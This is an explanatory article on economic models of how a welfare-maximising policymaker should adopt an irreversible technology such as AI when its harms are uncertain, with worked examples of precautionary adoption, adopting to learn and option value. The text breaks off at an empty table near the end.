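# Adopting an irreversible technology when its harms are uncertain: optimistic and pessimistic policymakers

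## What is the policymaker deciding, and what makes one optimistic or pessimistic?

Regulators often have to decide how widely to allow a new technology before anyone knows whether it does serious harm. Holding back a safe technology deprives people of its benefits for years, but a harmful one may be impossible to get rid of once it has spread. Economists study this choice with small mathematical models in which a single policymaker, who cares about society's welfare, picks a level of adoption now, may learn something, and picks again later. Most of the recent work concerns artificial intelligence, though little of the mathematics is specific to it.

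Policymakers have different beliefs about how likely the harm is. The main finding of this work is that the chance to learn makes their choices more similar. An optimist adopts less of the technology as a precaution, and a pessimist may allow some adoption to learn about the harm. Both choices differ from what the same policymaker would do with nothing to learn, so we describe that simpler case first.

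The models grew out of a public argument. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Economists had little to say then about whether slowing down a promising technology ever makes sense. By July, Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) had presented a model in which it does, because society learns about the risks over time. In November, Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) weighed faster economic growth against a risk of human extinction.

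In a January 2024 reply, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans argued that the right speed of adoption depends on how people discover the harm (Gans 2024). If testers can find it without releasing the technology, a delay gives them time to learn about it. If it shows up only once people are using the technology, nobody learns about it during a pause. Gans thought the second case more likely for harms such as misinformation or disruption to schooling, which depend on how people behave once they have the tool. *Economic Policy*, the journal that published the finished version (Gans 2025), also published a plain-language account, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in which the case for a pause depends on what anyone could learn during it.

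### The choice when there is nothing to learn

Gans's model has two periods. In each, the policymaker chooses the share of the economy that adopts the technology, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). This share is x₁ in the first period and x₂ in the second. Every unit of adoption brings a benefit b per period. If the technology is harmful, every unit also does damage d per period, even if nobody has noticed yet. The policymaker does not know whether the technology is harmful, and gives a probability μ (mu) that it is. This is the *prior*, the belief held before any evidence from adoption comes in. The policymaker also counts second-period welfare for less than first-period welfare, multiplying it by a discount factor δ (delta) between 0 and 1.

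Gans assumes that d is larger than b. Otherwise even a technology known to be harmful would be worth adopting, and there would be no decision to make. He also treats the benefit as known and only the damage as uncertain, reasoning that studies had already measured productivity gains from AI while the harms were still largely conjecture. This is a simplification, since the size of the benefits is also disputed, but it keeps all the uncertainty in one number.

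Suppose now that no evidence will ever arrive in time to be of use. The benefit of a unit of adoption is certain and the damage comes with probability μ, so a unit is worth b − μd in expectation. Over both periods, expected welfare is

x₁(b − μd) + δx₂(b − μd).

The bracket has the same value for every unit of adoption. If it is positive, each unit adds to welfare, so the policymaker should adopt everything in both periods. If it is negative, each unit reduces welfare, so the policymaker should adopt nothing. The bracket changes sign where μ equals b/d.

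Suppose b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9, so the dividing line is 1/3. A policymaker whose prior is 0.30 values each unit at 1 − 0.30 × 3 = 0.10, adopts everything, and expects total welfare of 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.19. A policymaker whose prior is 0.35 values each unit at 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05. Full adoption would yield −0.095 over the two periods, so this policymaker adopts nothing and gets zero. The two choose opposite policies for the whole economy, although their priors differ by only five percentage points and neither could justify a prior to the second decimal place.

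Part of that starkness comes from treating all adoption alike. In the published version of their paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) divide the economy into sectors where a disaster would do different amounts of damage. Their policymaker adopts first where the potential damage is low and moves on to more dangerous sectors as confidence grows, so adoption across the economy is gradual, although the choice within each sector is still yes or no.

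The discount factor does not affect where the line between optimistic and pessimistic policymakers falls, because it changes the size of the second-period gain or loss but not its sign. Whether adoption is reversible does not matter so far either, because a policymaker who will learn nothing has no reason to choose differently in the second period.

### Which side of the line

In this literature, a policymaker is *optimistic* if their prior lies below b/d, so that adoption has positive expected value without further learning, and *pessimistic* if it lies above b/d. Both terms depend on the stakes as well as the belief, so they are narrower than the everyday words and occasionally conflict with them.

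A policymaker who puts the probability of harm at 10% is clearly an optimist when b = 1 and d = 3. If d rises to 20, the dividing line drops to 5%, and the same policymaker becomes a pessimist and adopts nothing, even though their belief about the probability of harm hasn't changed. If d is only 1.5, the dividing line is two thirds, so even a policymaker who puts the probability at 60% counts as an optimist. Much of the public disagreement over AI could therefore be about how bad the harm would be (d), between people who roughly agree on how likely it is (μ).

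"Optimist" and "pessimist" describe a policymaker's prior, not their temperament. In the running example, an official with a prior of 0.30 is an optimist and one with a prior of 0.35 is a pessimist.

Attitude to risk is also a separate matter, and easier to confuse with belief. To a policymaker with a belief of 0.30, a unit of adoption is a gamble with a 70% chance of gaining 1 and a 30% chance of losing 2. Many sensible people would accept those odds as correct and still refuse the gamble, even though it gains 0.10 on average, because they dislike the spread of outcomes. The policymakers in Gans's model and in Acemoglu and Lensman's consider only the average, an assumption usually called risk neutrality.

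In Jones's simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending humanity, figures he chose for illustration. With both held fixed, the best policy depends heavily on a parameter for risk aversion, which governs how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. When the parameter is 1, the best policy is to run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by about 55 but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When it is 2, the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. The best policy also depends on beliefs about the danger. If the yearly risk is 2%, the best policy is never to start, whichever of the two values the parameter takes.

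A prior is mistaken when it departs from what the available evidence supports, and this can be true of an optimistic or a pessimistic prior. An optimistic policymaker who puts the chance of harm at 0.30 has not made an error just because the technology turns out to be harmful, since things with a 30% chance happen fairly often.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) uses "optimistic" differently from Gans. In its model, developers are optimistic when they expect less harm from an algorithm than the rest of society does. A developer who puts the probability of harm at 0.40 is optimistic in this sense if the public puts it at 0.60, but in the running example both would be pessimists in Gans's sense.

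### What cannot be undone

Adoption is *irreversible* when nobody can scale it back later, even after discovering harm. In Gans's notation, x₂ can be no smaller than x₁. If a policymaker allows half the economy to adopt the technology in the first period, at least half will still be using it in the second. If the technology is harmful, each adopting unit continues to lose d − b, which is 2 in the running example.

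The clearest case in AI is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, points out that developers cannot rescind access to weights they have published. A hosting site can take the files down, but people who have already downloaded them can still share them. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server.

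Acemoglu and Lensman offer a milder example of irreversibility, chatbots in secondary schools. Once pupils and teachers have built their work around chatbots, a ministry might be unable to roll back their use even with clear evidence that pupils were learning less. The obstacles are habit and the difficulty of enforcement, so the irreversibility is a matter of degree. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore give each sector a probability of being unable to abandon the technology when disaster strikes. Gans considers only fully reversible and fully irreversible adoption.

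The damage a technology does can be permanent even if the technology itself can be withdrawn. A drug regulator can pull a pill from pharmacies within days, but the people it injured stay injured. *Too Fast to Adjust*, a paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, gives an economic example in which AI spreads faster than workers can retrain and some leave the labour force for good. If a government later banned the software that displaced them, they still would not return. Extinction, in Jones's model, is the extreme case of permanent damage.

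In *Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010) drew a similar distinction between two meanings of the word that are often confused. One is the loss of flexibility, which gives a reason to give up something now to keep choices open. The other is the loss of something unique, which no amount of other goods could make up for. Gans's constraint is irreversibility in the first sense. In his model, damage stops when adoption stops, so a policymaker who can withdraw the technology can avoid all further damage. Modelling damage that outlasts the technology would require a different second period, in which the losses continue after the benefits have ended.

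### No news is good news

Between the two periods, the policymaker may learn more about whether the technology is harmful. The models describe this learning with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The revision depends on how likely the evidence would be if the technology were harmful, compared with if it were safe.

Gans supposes that a harmful technology reveals itself during the first period with probability x₁, the share of the economy using it. A safe technology never raises a false alarm. An alarm therefore settles the question, and the policymaker's probability of harm jumps to 1. Silence is weaker evidence, because a harmful technology may simply have gone unnoticed. After silence the revised probability, or *posterior*, is

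μ(1 − x₁) / (μ(1 − x₁) + 1 − μ).

Suppose the prior probability of harm is 0.30 and half the economy adopts. Out of a hundred such technologies, 30 would be harmful, and the harm would show up in the first period for 15 of those. Of the remaining 85, 15 are harmful and 70 are safe, so if no harm appears in the first period, the probability of harm falls from 30% to 15/85, or about 18%. Seeing no harm would have left the probability at 30% if no one had adopted, and lowered it to zero if everyone had.

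In this sense, no news is good news, but a policymaker can't count on growing more confident. Before the first period, there is a 15% chance of an alarm, which would raise the belief to 100%, and an 85% chance of silence, which would lower it to about 18%. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by their chances, is exactly the 30% the policymaker began with.

For the policymaker at 0.35, the same quiet period with half the economy adopting lowers the belief to about 21%. That is well under the dividing line of one third, so a policymaker who began by rejecting the technology would now want full adoption. But when evidence comes only through use, which economists call *learning by doing*, somebody must first adopt a technology that the policymaker expects to do more harm than good. Acemoglu and Lensman instead assume *learning by waiting*, in which evidence arrives with time whatever the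 level of adoption. Gans calls his version of this assumption lab learning, and replaces x₁ in the formula with a fixed number λ (lambda). With λ at one half, a quiet period lowers 0.35 to the same 21% without anyone having used the technology.

Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses of a new technology before it is widely used. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning at once. It also allows for cases where neither is enough by itself, such as a side effect that becomes visible only after many people have used the technology and enough time has passed.

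## Why can waiting be better than adopting when adoption cannot be undone?

When evidence about a technology arrives with time, a policymaker can get it by delaying adoption, but loses whatever benefits a safe technology would have brought in the meantime. If adoption were reversible, the policymaker could avoid that loss by adopting now and withdrawing on bad news. Waiting can be better when adoption is irreversible because bad news that arrives after adoption comes too late to act on.

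Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the decision to develop a wild area. Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. The usual cost–benefit calculation replaced each uncertain benefit with its expected value and favoured the project if the total was positive. Both papers showed that planners who calculate this way, even risk-neutral ones, approve irreversible projects too often when better information is coming.

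### The running example with news on the way

Suppose that adoption is irreversible, and that researchers will know for certain by the end of the first period whether the technology is harmful, however many people are using it. A policymaker with a prior of 0.30 who adopts fully now still expects 0.19 over the two periods, because they can't reverse adoption if the technology proves harmful. A policymaker who waits gets nothing in the first period. In the second, there is a 70% chance that the technology is safe and full adoption brings 1, and a 30% chance that it is harmful and the policymaker doesn't adopt it. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63, more than three times as much as adopting now.

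Out of a hundred such technologies, 70 would be safe and 30 harmful. In the first period, waiting forgoes a benefit of 1 on each safe technology, or 70 in all, and avoids a loss of 2 on each harmful one, or 60 in all. Adoption is ahead by 10 in that period, which is why this policymaker counts as an optimist. But because adoption cannot be undone, each harmful technology would also lose 2 in the second period, worth 1.8 today, or 54 in all. This further loss is more than five times the first-period gain from adopting.

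| Prior | Value of adopting everything now | Value of waiting for the news | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.33 | 0.81 | adopt |
| 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.72 | adopt |
| 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.675 | wait |
| 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.63 | wait |
| 0.35 | −0.095 | 0.585 | wait |

In general, adopting at once is better only if the expected first-period gain, b − μd, is larger than the expected cost of being stuck, δμ(d − b). Rearranging this gives

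μ < b / (d + δ(d − b)),

which is 1/4.8, or about 0.208. Without news the dividing line was one third. The prospect of news therefore changes the first-period choice only of optimists whose priors lie between 0.208 and 0.333. More confident optimists adopt everything regardless, and pessimists were going to hold back anyway.

Pessimists do gain from the news, though. A policymaker with a prior of 0.35 would never allow the technology if there were nothing to learn. If news is coming, the same policymaker has a 65% chance of allowing it in the second period, and the expected value of the decision rises from zero to 0.585.

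Waiting can be better than adopting even when the news it brings is incomplete. For the policymaker at 0.30, a test that detects a harmful technology only one time in five is just enough to justify the delay, because it makes waiting worth 0.198. Without a test, waiting is worth only 0.09, the value of adopting one period late.

The two periods also need not be equally long. If the tests take a year and the technology would then stay in use for decades, the second period might count for ten times as much as the first. Replacing δ with 10 lowers the cut-off from 0.208 to about 0.043, so a policymaker who thought the probability of harm was only 5% would still do better to wait a year.

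### Option value and quasi-option value

Economists have two measures of what waiting adds, with confusingly similar names, and *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) explains the difference. *Quasi-option value*, which grew out of the work of Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is the value of the coming news to a policymaker who has not yet adopted. At a prior of 0.30, a policymaker who has held off expects 0.63 with news and 0.09 without it, so the quasi-option value is 0.54 per technology, the same quantity as the 54 lost on the hundred technologies.

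*Option value*, in the sense Dixit and Pindyck made standard in the study of business investment, is the gain from being free to wait for the news rather than having to choose now or never. The policymaker at 0.30 would adopt if forced to choose now or never, and would expect 0.19. With the freedom to wait, the policymaker expects 0.63, so the option value is 0.63 − 0.19 = 0.44. Fisher later tried to prove that this measure is equivalent to the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option value, but Mensink and Requate (2005) found flaws in the proof in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*.

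The distinction between option value and quasi-option value matters because quasi-option value can be positive even when waiting is a mistake. At a prior of 0.10, the news would be worth 0.18 to a policymaker who had waited. But adopting now brings an expected 0.70 in the first period alone, so the option value is zero and the policymaker should adopt. An optimist should adopt now if the first-period gain exceeds the quasi-option value. Quasi-option value is highest, at 0.60, when the prior is one third and the policymaker is indifferent between the two policies until the evidence arrives.

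Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, prove that quasi-option value, which they call option value, is never negative. A planner who learns the truth before choosing an action does at least as well on average as one who must choose beforehand. Formally, the expected value of the maximum is never less than the maximum of the expected values.

Fisher and Hanemann also work through a partly hypothetical case about a perennial wild relative of maize found in a remote part of the Sierra de Manantlán in Mexico. Plant breeders might use it to produce cheaper corn, but only if nobody develops the land first. They put the chance of any benefit from preserving the land at 25% and the chance of a benefit from developing it at 90%. The expected future benefits were $3.1 billion for development and under $0.8 billion for preservation, but the quasi-option value was still $328 million. A planner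 should therefore develop the land only if development brings at least $328 million more than preservation in the first period. A planner who ignored the possibility of learning would develop it for any immediate gain.

Fisher and Hanemann assume that developing the plant's habitat does not affect what people learn about the plant. This is reasonable for botany, where the evidence comes from searching the area and studying what grows there, but less reasonable for the AI harms Gans had in mind.

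### When better information calls for less caution

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that when the choice is all or nothing, the prospect of better information never makes a fully irreversible step more attractive, whatever the planner's attitude to risk. Better information can raise only the value of holding back, because going ahead leaves nothing more to decide.

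The problem is harder when the planner can choose how much to do, and when today's choice affects later welfare in ways other than limiting later options. Epstein's test for such cases depends on how one more unit of action today changes the best welfare the planner can reach later, and how that change varies with what the planner will then believe. Better information spreads those later beliefs more widely around the prior without moving their average. If the effect of the extra unit is a concave function of the belief (its graph bends downwards), the wider spread lowers the average effect and the planner should do less today. If the function is convex (its graph bends upwards), the planner should do more.

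Gans's model with irreversible adoption passes this test. If the policymaker's later belief, p, is below one third, they will want full adoption, so having adopted a unit earlier makes no difference to the second period. If p is above one third, they will want to withdraw that unit but cannot, which lowers their second-period payoff by 3p − 1. The graph of this effect against p is flat at zero up to one third and then slopes down, so it is concave. At a prior of 0.30, the average effect is zero without news. With complete news, it is −2 in 30% of cases and zero otherwise, which averages −0.6, or −0.54 after discounting. This 0.54 is the quasi-option value again, here measured as a loss from adopting.

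Epstein gives an example in which the prospect of better information doesn't always favor waiting. A saver will soon learn more about the return on an investment. Spending money is irreversible, which is a reason to spend less until the news arrives. But the saver also expects to invest more wisely after the news, and so to be better off, and can therefore afford to spend more today. Which effect is larger depends on relative risk aversion, the same kind of parameter that mattered so much in Jones's model. The prospect of better information makes people save more if relative risk aversion is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1.

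In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) applied this reasoning to the precautionary principle. Under the version from the Rio conference on the environment, governments may not use scientific doubt as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious and irreversible damage. In the paper's model, society consumes a good that may turn out to be toxic. The damage comes in the second period and is proportional to total consumption so far, minus the share of early consumption that has decayed. The question is whether society should consume less today if scientists will know more tomorrow.

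Leaving irreversibility aside at first, they find that it should only if

P ≥ 2A.

Here A is absolute risk aversion (−v″/v′ for a utility function v), which measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses its value as people consume more. P is absolute prudence (−v‴/v″), which measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes people save. Both matter because better information has two opposing effects on current consumption. It makes society richer on average, since people will consume more of the good if it is safe and less if it is toxic, and a society that expects to be richer consumes more now. It also makes future consumption harder to predict, because it depends on what the scientists find, and a prudent society responds by consuming less now. The condition gives how strong prudence must be for the second effect to outweigh the first.

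The condition is easier to judge when relative risk aversion is a constant, γ (gamma). At consumption c, A is then γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition becomes γ + 1 ≥ 2γ, or γ ≤ 1. Gollier and colleagues note that published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100. Jones used γ = 1, the borderline where better information makes no difference, and γ = 2, where better information justifies less caution.

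Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution. In a numerical example with γ at 0.5, moving from no information to moderately good information cuts first-period consumption from 10 to 4 if society can later undo its consumption, and to less than 2 if it cannot. With γ at 2, the effects of information and irreversibility pull in opposite directions, and a small improvement in information can lower or raise consumption, depending on how much scientists were already going to learn.

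Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, object that conditions like these are sufficient for caution but not necessary. The example with γ at 2 partly supports them, because some improvements in information lower consumption there even though the condition fails. They also question whether risk aversion is why the prospect of information can reduce savings. The standard utility function uses one number for both dislike of risk and dislike of uneven consumption over time, so they simulated Epstein's savings problem with a separate number for each. When people did not mind shifting consumption between periods, the prospect of information never reduced their savings, however much they disliked risk. It could do so only when people wanted steady consumption.

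The result still holds for Gans's policymaker, who is risk neutral and adds up benefits over time. But the rule is weaker when harms build up with use and society strongly prefers steady consumption.

Caution can be irreversible too. The OECD's guidance on cost–benefit analysis recognizes that a policy may have unrecoverable costs. Gollier and colleagues cite the example of a government that invests in pollution control, learns that the damage is small, and can't quickly turn the equipment back into money. If holding back a technology drives a new industry abroad for good, waiting also closes off a choice, and the policymaker has to weigh one kind of irreversibility against the other.

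### How long to wait, sector by sector

With only two periods, the policymaker can wait once or not at all. Acemoglu and Lensman let time run continuously, so their planner also chooses when to stop waiting. Every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one. The old technology improves at a yearly rate g_O and the new one at a faster rate g_N.

The danger is a disaster, meaning that the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses. The planner assigns a probability μ to a disaster ever coming. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate λ per year, so λ = 0.05 means an average wait of 20 years. (In Gans's formula, λ was a probability.) Once disaster strikes, each sector using the new technology suffers damage equal to m times the technology's quality for as long as it keeps using it, and m varies by sector. Every sector that can switch back to the old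 technology does so, but each has a probability η (eta) of being stuck with the new one.

If the prior was μ₀ and no disaster has come, the belief after t years is

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀).

This has the same form as the posterior in Gans's model, where e^(−λt) is the chance that a harmful technology has shown no harm so far. With λ at 0.05 per year, the odds of disaster halve about every 14 years if no harm appears. A planner who starts with a 20% probability of disaster would lower it to about 8% after 20 years without harm.

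A sector should switch when its extra output today exceeds the expected cost of getting stuck. Write R for the quality of the old technology as a fraction of the new one's, α (alpha) for how well the new technology suits the sector, and ρ (rho) for the yearly discount rate. The condition for switching is then

α − R > μλη × [R/(ρ − g_O) + (m − α)/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the gain from switching now. On the right, μλη is the chance per year of a disaster that leaves the sector stuck, and the bracket is the total loss from being stuck from then on. This loss is the output the old technology would have produced, plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new technology's output. This is the same comparison as in the running example, where the gain was 0.10 and the expected loss was 0.54.

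The damage level at which the two sides are equal is the adoption threshold, L, which Acemoglu and Lensman give as their equation 8:

(L − α)/(ρ − g_N) = (α − R)/(μλη) − R/(ρ − g_O).

Sectors with m below the threshold L switch, and the rest wait. L rises over time because μ falls with each year without harm and because the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, so adoption is gradual.

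Adoption also tends to speed up. The threshold depends on 1/μ, which grows roughly exponentially during a quiet spell. A fall in the belief μ from 4% to 2% raises 1/μ by 25, while a fall from 20% to 10% raises it by only 5. In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, described below, adoption takes 17 years to spread from the first sector to half the economy and only 8 more to reach the rest.

This shape depends on how sectors differ. Acemoglu and Lensman, in their *Online Appendix* (2024), consider an economy in which every sector faces the same damage but some benefit more than others. Learning then tends to make adoption slow down as the technology spreads.

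### Why faster progress can mean slower adoption

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should often be adopted more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster. If damage grows with quality, a sector that cannot stop using a fast-improving technology suffers losses that also grow fast.

The size of the effect depends on the gap between the discount rate, ρ, and the technology's growth rate, g_N. If ρ is 4%, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows at g_N has a present value of 71 when g_N is 2.6% and 500 when g_N is 3.8%. Faster growth also means that a delay of a few years gives up a smaller share of the technology's value, because most of that value lies far in the future. As growth approaches the discount rate, optimal adoption falls towards zero.

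Both parts of the argument depend on the damage being large and growing with capability. In the online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman also work out the case of fixed damage, where faster growth speeds up adoption and the whole process is much quicker. They consider growing damage more natural for AI, as with disinformation, which does more harm when a system writes better. Fixed damage would be the better assumption for a harm that has a ceiling, such as the loss of a particular set of jobs.

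### Forty years, or sixty

To estimate the delay, Acemoglu and Lensman assume 2% growth under the old technology and a 4% discount rate. They also assume that damage ranges across sectors from one to five times output, and that half of the sectors using the new technology cannot switch back. For the prior probability of disaster, they start with a survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10%, and double that to 20% to allow for lesser disasters. Optimal adoption then takes about 40 years to complete if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

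However, the first sectors adopt earlier when growth is faster, because the new technology gets ahead of the old one sooner. Solving equation 8 for the dates shows that they adopt in about year 9 if the new technology grows at 3.8%, compared with year 18 at 2.6%. Adoption under slower growth overtakes adoption under faster growth around year 22, when only about 7% of the economy has switched in either case.

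The same equation shows how much the prior matters. These are the results at 2.6% growth, assuming no disaster occurs:

| Prior | First sector adopts (year) | Last sector adopts (year) | Belief when adoption starts | New technology's lead when adoption starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.2 | 23.5 | 3.5% | 4% |
| 20% | 18.1 | 43.1 | 9% | 11% |
| 50% | 31.9 | 63.7 | 17% | 21% |

All three planners end up adopting everywhere, but the one who starts at 50% finishes 40 years after the one who starts at 5%.

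The planners' beliefs follow the same path at different dates. After about 28 quiet years, the planner who began at 50% has come down to 20%, where the middle planner started. The more pessimistic planner then starts adopting only four years later, whereas the middle planner waited 18 years, because the technology has improved in the meantime. By year 28 the new technology is 18% better than the old one, and a bigger gain justifies a bigger risk. For the same reason, the more pessimistic planners start adopting while they still think disaster fairly likely.

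Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers are illustrative, and some of the delay comes from their choice of starting point. In year 0 the two technologies are equally good, so switching gains nothing and even a small risk is enough to postpone it. If the new technology started out 20% better, a planner with a 20% prior would begin adopting it in year 3 instead of year 18. The end date would move less, from year 43 to year 35, because by then the planner is waiting mainly for the belief to fall before adopting in the most dangerous sectors.

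Doubling the arrival rate λ, so that a disaster comes after 10 years on average, makes each quiet year more reassuring but also raises the near-term risk of a disaster while the belief in harm is still high. These effects nearly cancel at first, and adoption starts in year 17 instead of 18. Later the reassurance has the larger effect, and the last sector adopts in year 32 instead of 43.

The case for waiting depends most on the assumption that the planner can learn about the harm before anyone uses the technology. In the main example, nobody uses it for the first 18 years, yet the probability the planner assigns to a disaster falls from 20% to 9%. If the harm could show up only through use, that probability would still be 20%, and the only reason to adopt in year 18 rather than year 0 would be that the technology had improved.

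## What do optimists and pessimists do when harm shows up only through use?

If harm shows up only when people use a technology, a pause brings no evidence. An optimist with a prior of 0.30 who waits one period still has a prior of 0.30 afterward, and has gone without the technology for nothing. A pessimist with a prior of 0.35 who refuses the technology never finds out whether refusing was a mistake, unless evidence arrives from another country that allowed the technology.

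Environmental economists debating Arrow and Fisher's result had already noticed that the case for holding back is different if only development can produce the information. Gans works out what this means for optimists and pessimists, both when they can withdraw the technology and when they can't.

### Working backwards from the second period

In Gans's model, if a share x of the economy adopts a harmful technology in the first period, the policymaker discovers the harm before the second period with probability x. Otherwise the policymaker discovers it only at the end of the second period, when no decisions remain.

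There are three possible situations when the second period begins. With probability μx, the technology is harmful and the policymaker knows it. With probability μ(1 − x), it is harmful and nobody has noticed. With probability 1 − μ, it is safe. The policymaker can't tell the last two apart, and after a quiet first period gives harm the probability

μ(1 − x) / (1 − μx),

which is the posterior from before with the denominator tidied up.

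The way to solve a problem like this is to start at the end. Suppose the policymaker plans to adopt everything in the second period unless harm has appeared, and can withdraw completely if it has. A safe technology then brings b, an unnoticed harmful one loses d − b, and a noticed one brings nothing. Before the first period begins, this plan has an expected second-period value of

(1 − μ)b − μ(1 − x)(d − b) = b − μd + μx(d − b).

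On the right-hand side, b − μd is the policymaker's expected payoff from adopting everything regardless of the news. The second term, μx(d − b), is the value added by the news, which lets the policymaker avoid a loss of d − b with probability μx. For the pessimist, with μ = 0.35, the first term is −0.05. If half the economy adopts in the first period, the second term is 0.35 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.35, so the plan is worth 0.30.

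### If the policymaker can withdraw the technology

Thomas Midgley invented both leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon, which were useful but turned out to do serious damage. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, cites them as technologies that governments eventually banned. His reversible case is an idealised version of this, in which governments ban the technology as soon as anyone notices the harm, and all the damage stops at once.

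After a quiet first period, the policymaker adopts everything if the plan above has a positive value and nothing if it doesn't. Expected welfare over both periods is therefore

x(b − μd) + δ × max(0, b − μd + μx(d − b)).

For an optimist, both terms rise with x, so the best choice is to adopt everything, as it would be with nothing to learn. Here, full adoption also reveals any harm for certain, and the policymaker can act on it. At a prior of 0.30, the first period brings an expected 0.10. The second brings 0.63 after discounting, the same as for a policymaker who waits for certain news. The total is 0.73, compared with 0.19 for an optimist who learns nothing.

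A pessimist loses μd − b on each unit adopted in the first period, and gains something in return only if seeing no harm would change the second-period decision. With a prior of 0.35, this requires first-period adoption of at least 7%. Below that, the posterior stays above one third even when no harm appears, so the policymaker would refuse the technology anyway and gain nothing from the trial. Above 7%, each extra unit loses 0.05 now and adds 0.63 to the expected later payoff. The total value is 0.10 if a quarter of the economy adopts in the first period, 0.245 if half does, and 0.535 if everybody does.

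Since the gain keeps growing at the same rate, a pessimist who experiments at all should adopt everything. Full adoption is worth b − μd in the first period and δ(1 − μ)b in the second, and the sum is positive if

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

This is 1.9/3.9, or about 0.487, in the running example. It is always above b/d, because d is larger than b, so some pessimists should always adopt to learn. A policymaker who puts the probability of harm at 0.45 expects to lose 0.35 in the first period, but has a 55% chance of using the technology safely in the second. That chance is worth 0.495, so the expected net gain is 0.145. At 0.50, the expected first-period loss is 0.50 and the later gain is only 0.45, so the policymaker should refuse.

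Gans's January 2024 draft prints the denominator as d − δb, which would raise the cut-off to 0.905. The preceding line of the proof correctly gives d + δb. A policymaker who used the misprinted cut-off would fully adopt the technology at a prior of 0.90, losing 1.70 in the first period for a one-in-ten chance of using it later.

The argument works even if full adoption wouldn't prove whether the technology is harmful. Gans notes that the evidence only needs to be good enough to change a pessimist's mind when no harm appears. For example, the pessimist at 0.35 should still adopt fully as long as universal use would expose a harmful technology more than about 15% of the time.

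The length of the second period matters more. If it counts for ten times as much as the first, because the trial lasts a year and the technology would stay in use for decades, the cut-off rises to 11/13, or about 0.85. A policymaker who thought the technology was probably harmful would then expose the whole population to it for a year to learn whether it was. Gans's assumptions imply this only because they include that withdrawal ends the damage. For a harm that persists after withdrawal, as lead poisoning does, the first-period loss would be much larger than μd − b.

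### If adoption cannot be undone

Social media is closer to the irreversible case. Gans cites the widespread concern that it harms children's mental health, and sees no simple regulatory solution because the platforms are everywhere. In the model, adoption stays at x even after bad news, and society keeps losing x(d − b).

From the start of the first period, the chance of ending up in this position is μx, so the expected loss is μx × x(d − b), or μx²(d − b). Subtracting it, with discounting, from the value of the reversible plan gives

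x(b − μd) + δ[b − μd + μx(d − b)] − δμx²(d − b),

which simplifies to

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The first term, (x + δ)(b − μd), is the policymaker's expected payoff from adopting x now and everything later, whatever happens in between. It is positive for optimists and negative for pessimists.

The second term, δμ(d − b)x(1 − x), is the gain from being able to stop. Stopping helps only if the technology is harmful (μ), the first adopters reveal the harm (x), and part of the economy has not yet adopted (1 − x). Each unit spared saves d − b in the second period, which is worth δ(d − b) today. The product x(1 − x) is zero if nobody adopts, because the harm is not revealed, and also if everyone adopts, because nobody is left to spare. It is largest when x is one half.

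The policymaker should increase adoption until one more unit adds nothing to expected welfare. Setting the derivative to zero,

b − μd + δμ(d − b)(1 − 2x) = 0,

gives

x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / (2δμ(d − b)).

If only learning mattered, the policymaker would adopt the technology in exactly half the economy. The fraction on the right adjusts that share for what the policymaker expects from the technology. It is positive for optimists, who adopt more than half, and negative for pessimists, who adopt less than half if they adopt at all. For an optimist, the share reaches 1 when b − μd equals δμ(d − b), and more optimistic policymakers also adopt the technology everywhere.

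For a policymaker with a prior of 0.30, the best level is 0.5 + 0.10/1.08, or 59%, and the expected value is 0.280. For one with a prior of 0.35, the best level is 0.5 − 0.05/1.26, or 46%, and the expected value is 0.088. If there were nothing to learn, the first would choose 100% and the second 0%. The prospect of learning therefore narrows the gap between them from 100 percentage points to 13.

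The optimist holds back 41% of the economy at first to limit what cannot be undone. This is *precautionary adoption*, which means initially adopting less than one's beliefs alone would justify. The pessimist lets 46% go ahead at first, more than beliefs alone would justify, because use reveals whether there is harm. This is *adopting to learn*. The table shows where the values come from for a hundred technologies of each kind.

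| Gain or loss per hundred technologies | Optimist (0.30) adopts everything | Optimist (0.30) adopts 59% | Pessimist (0.35) adopts 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
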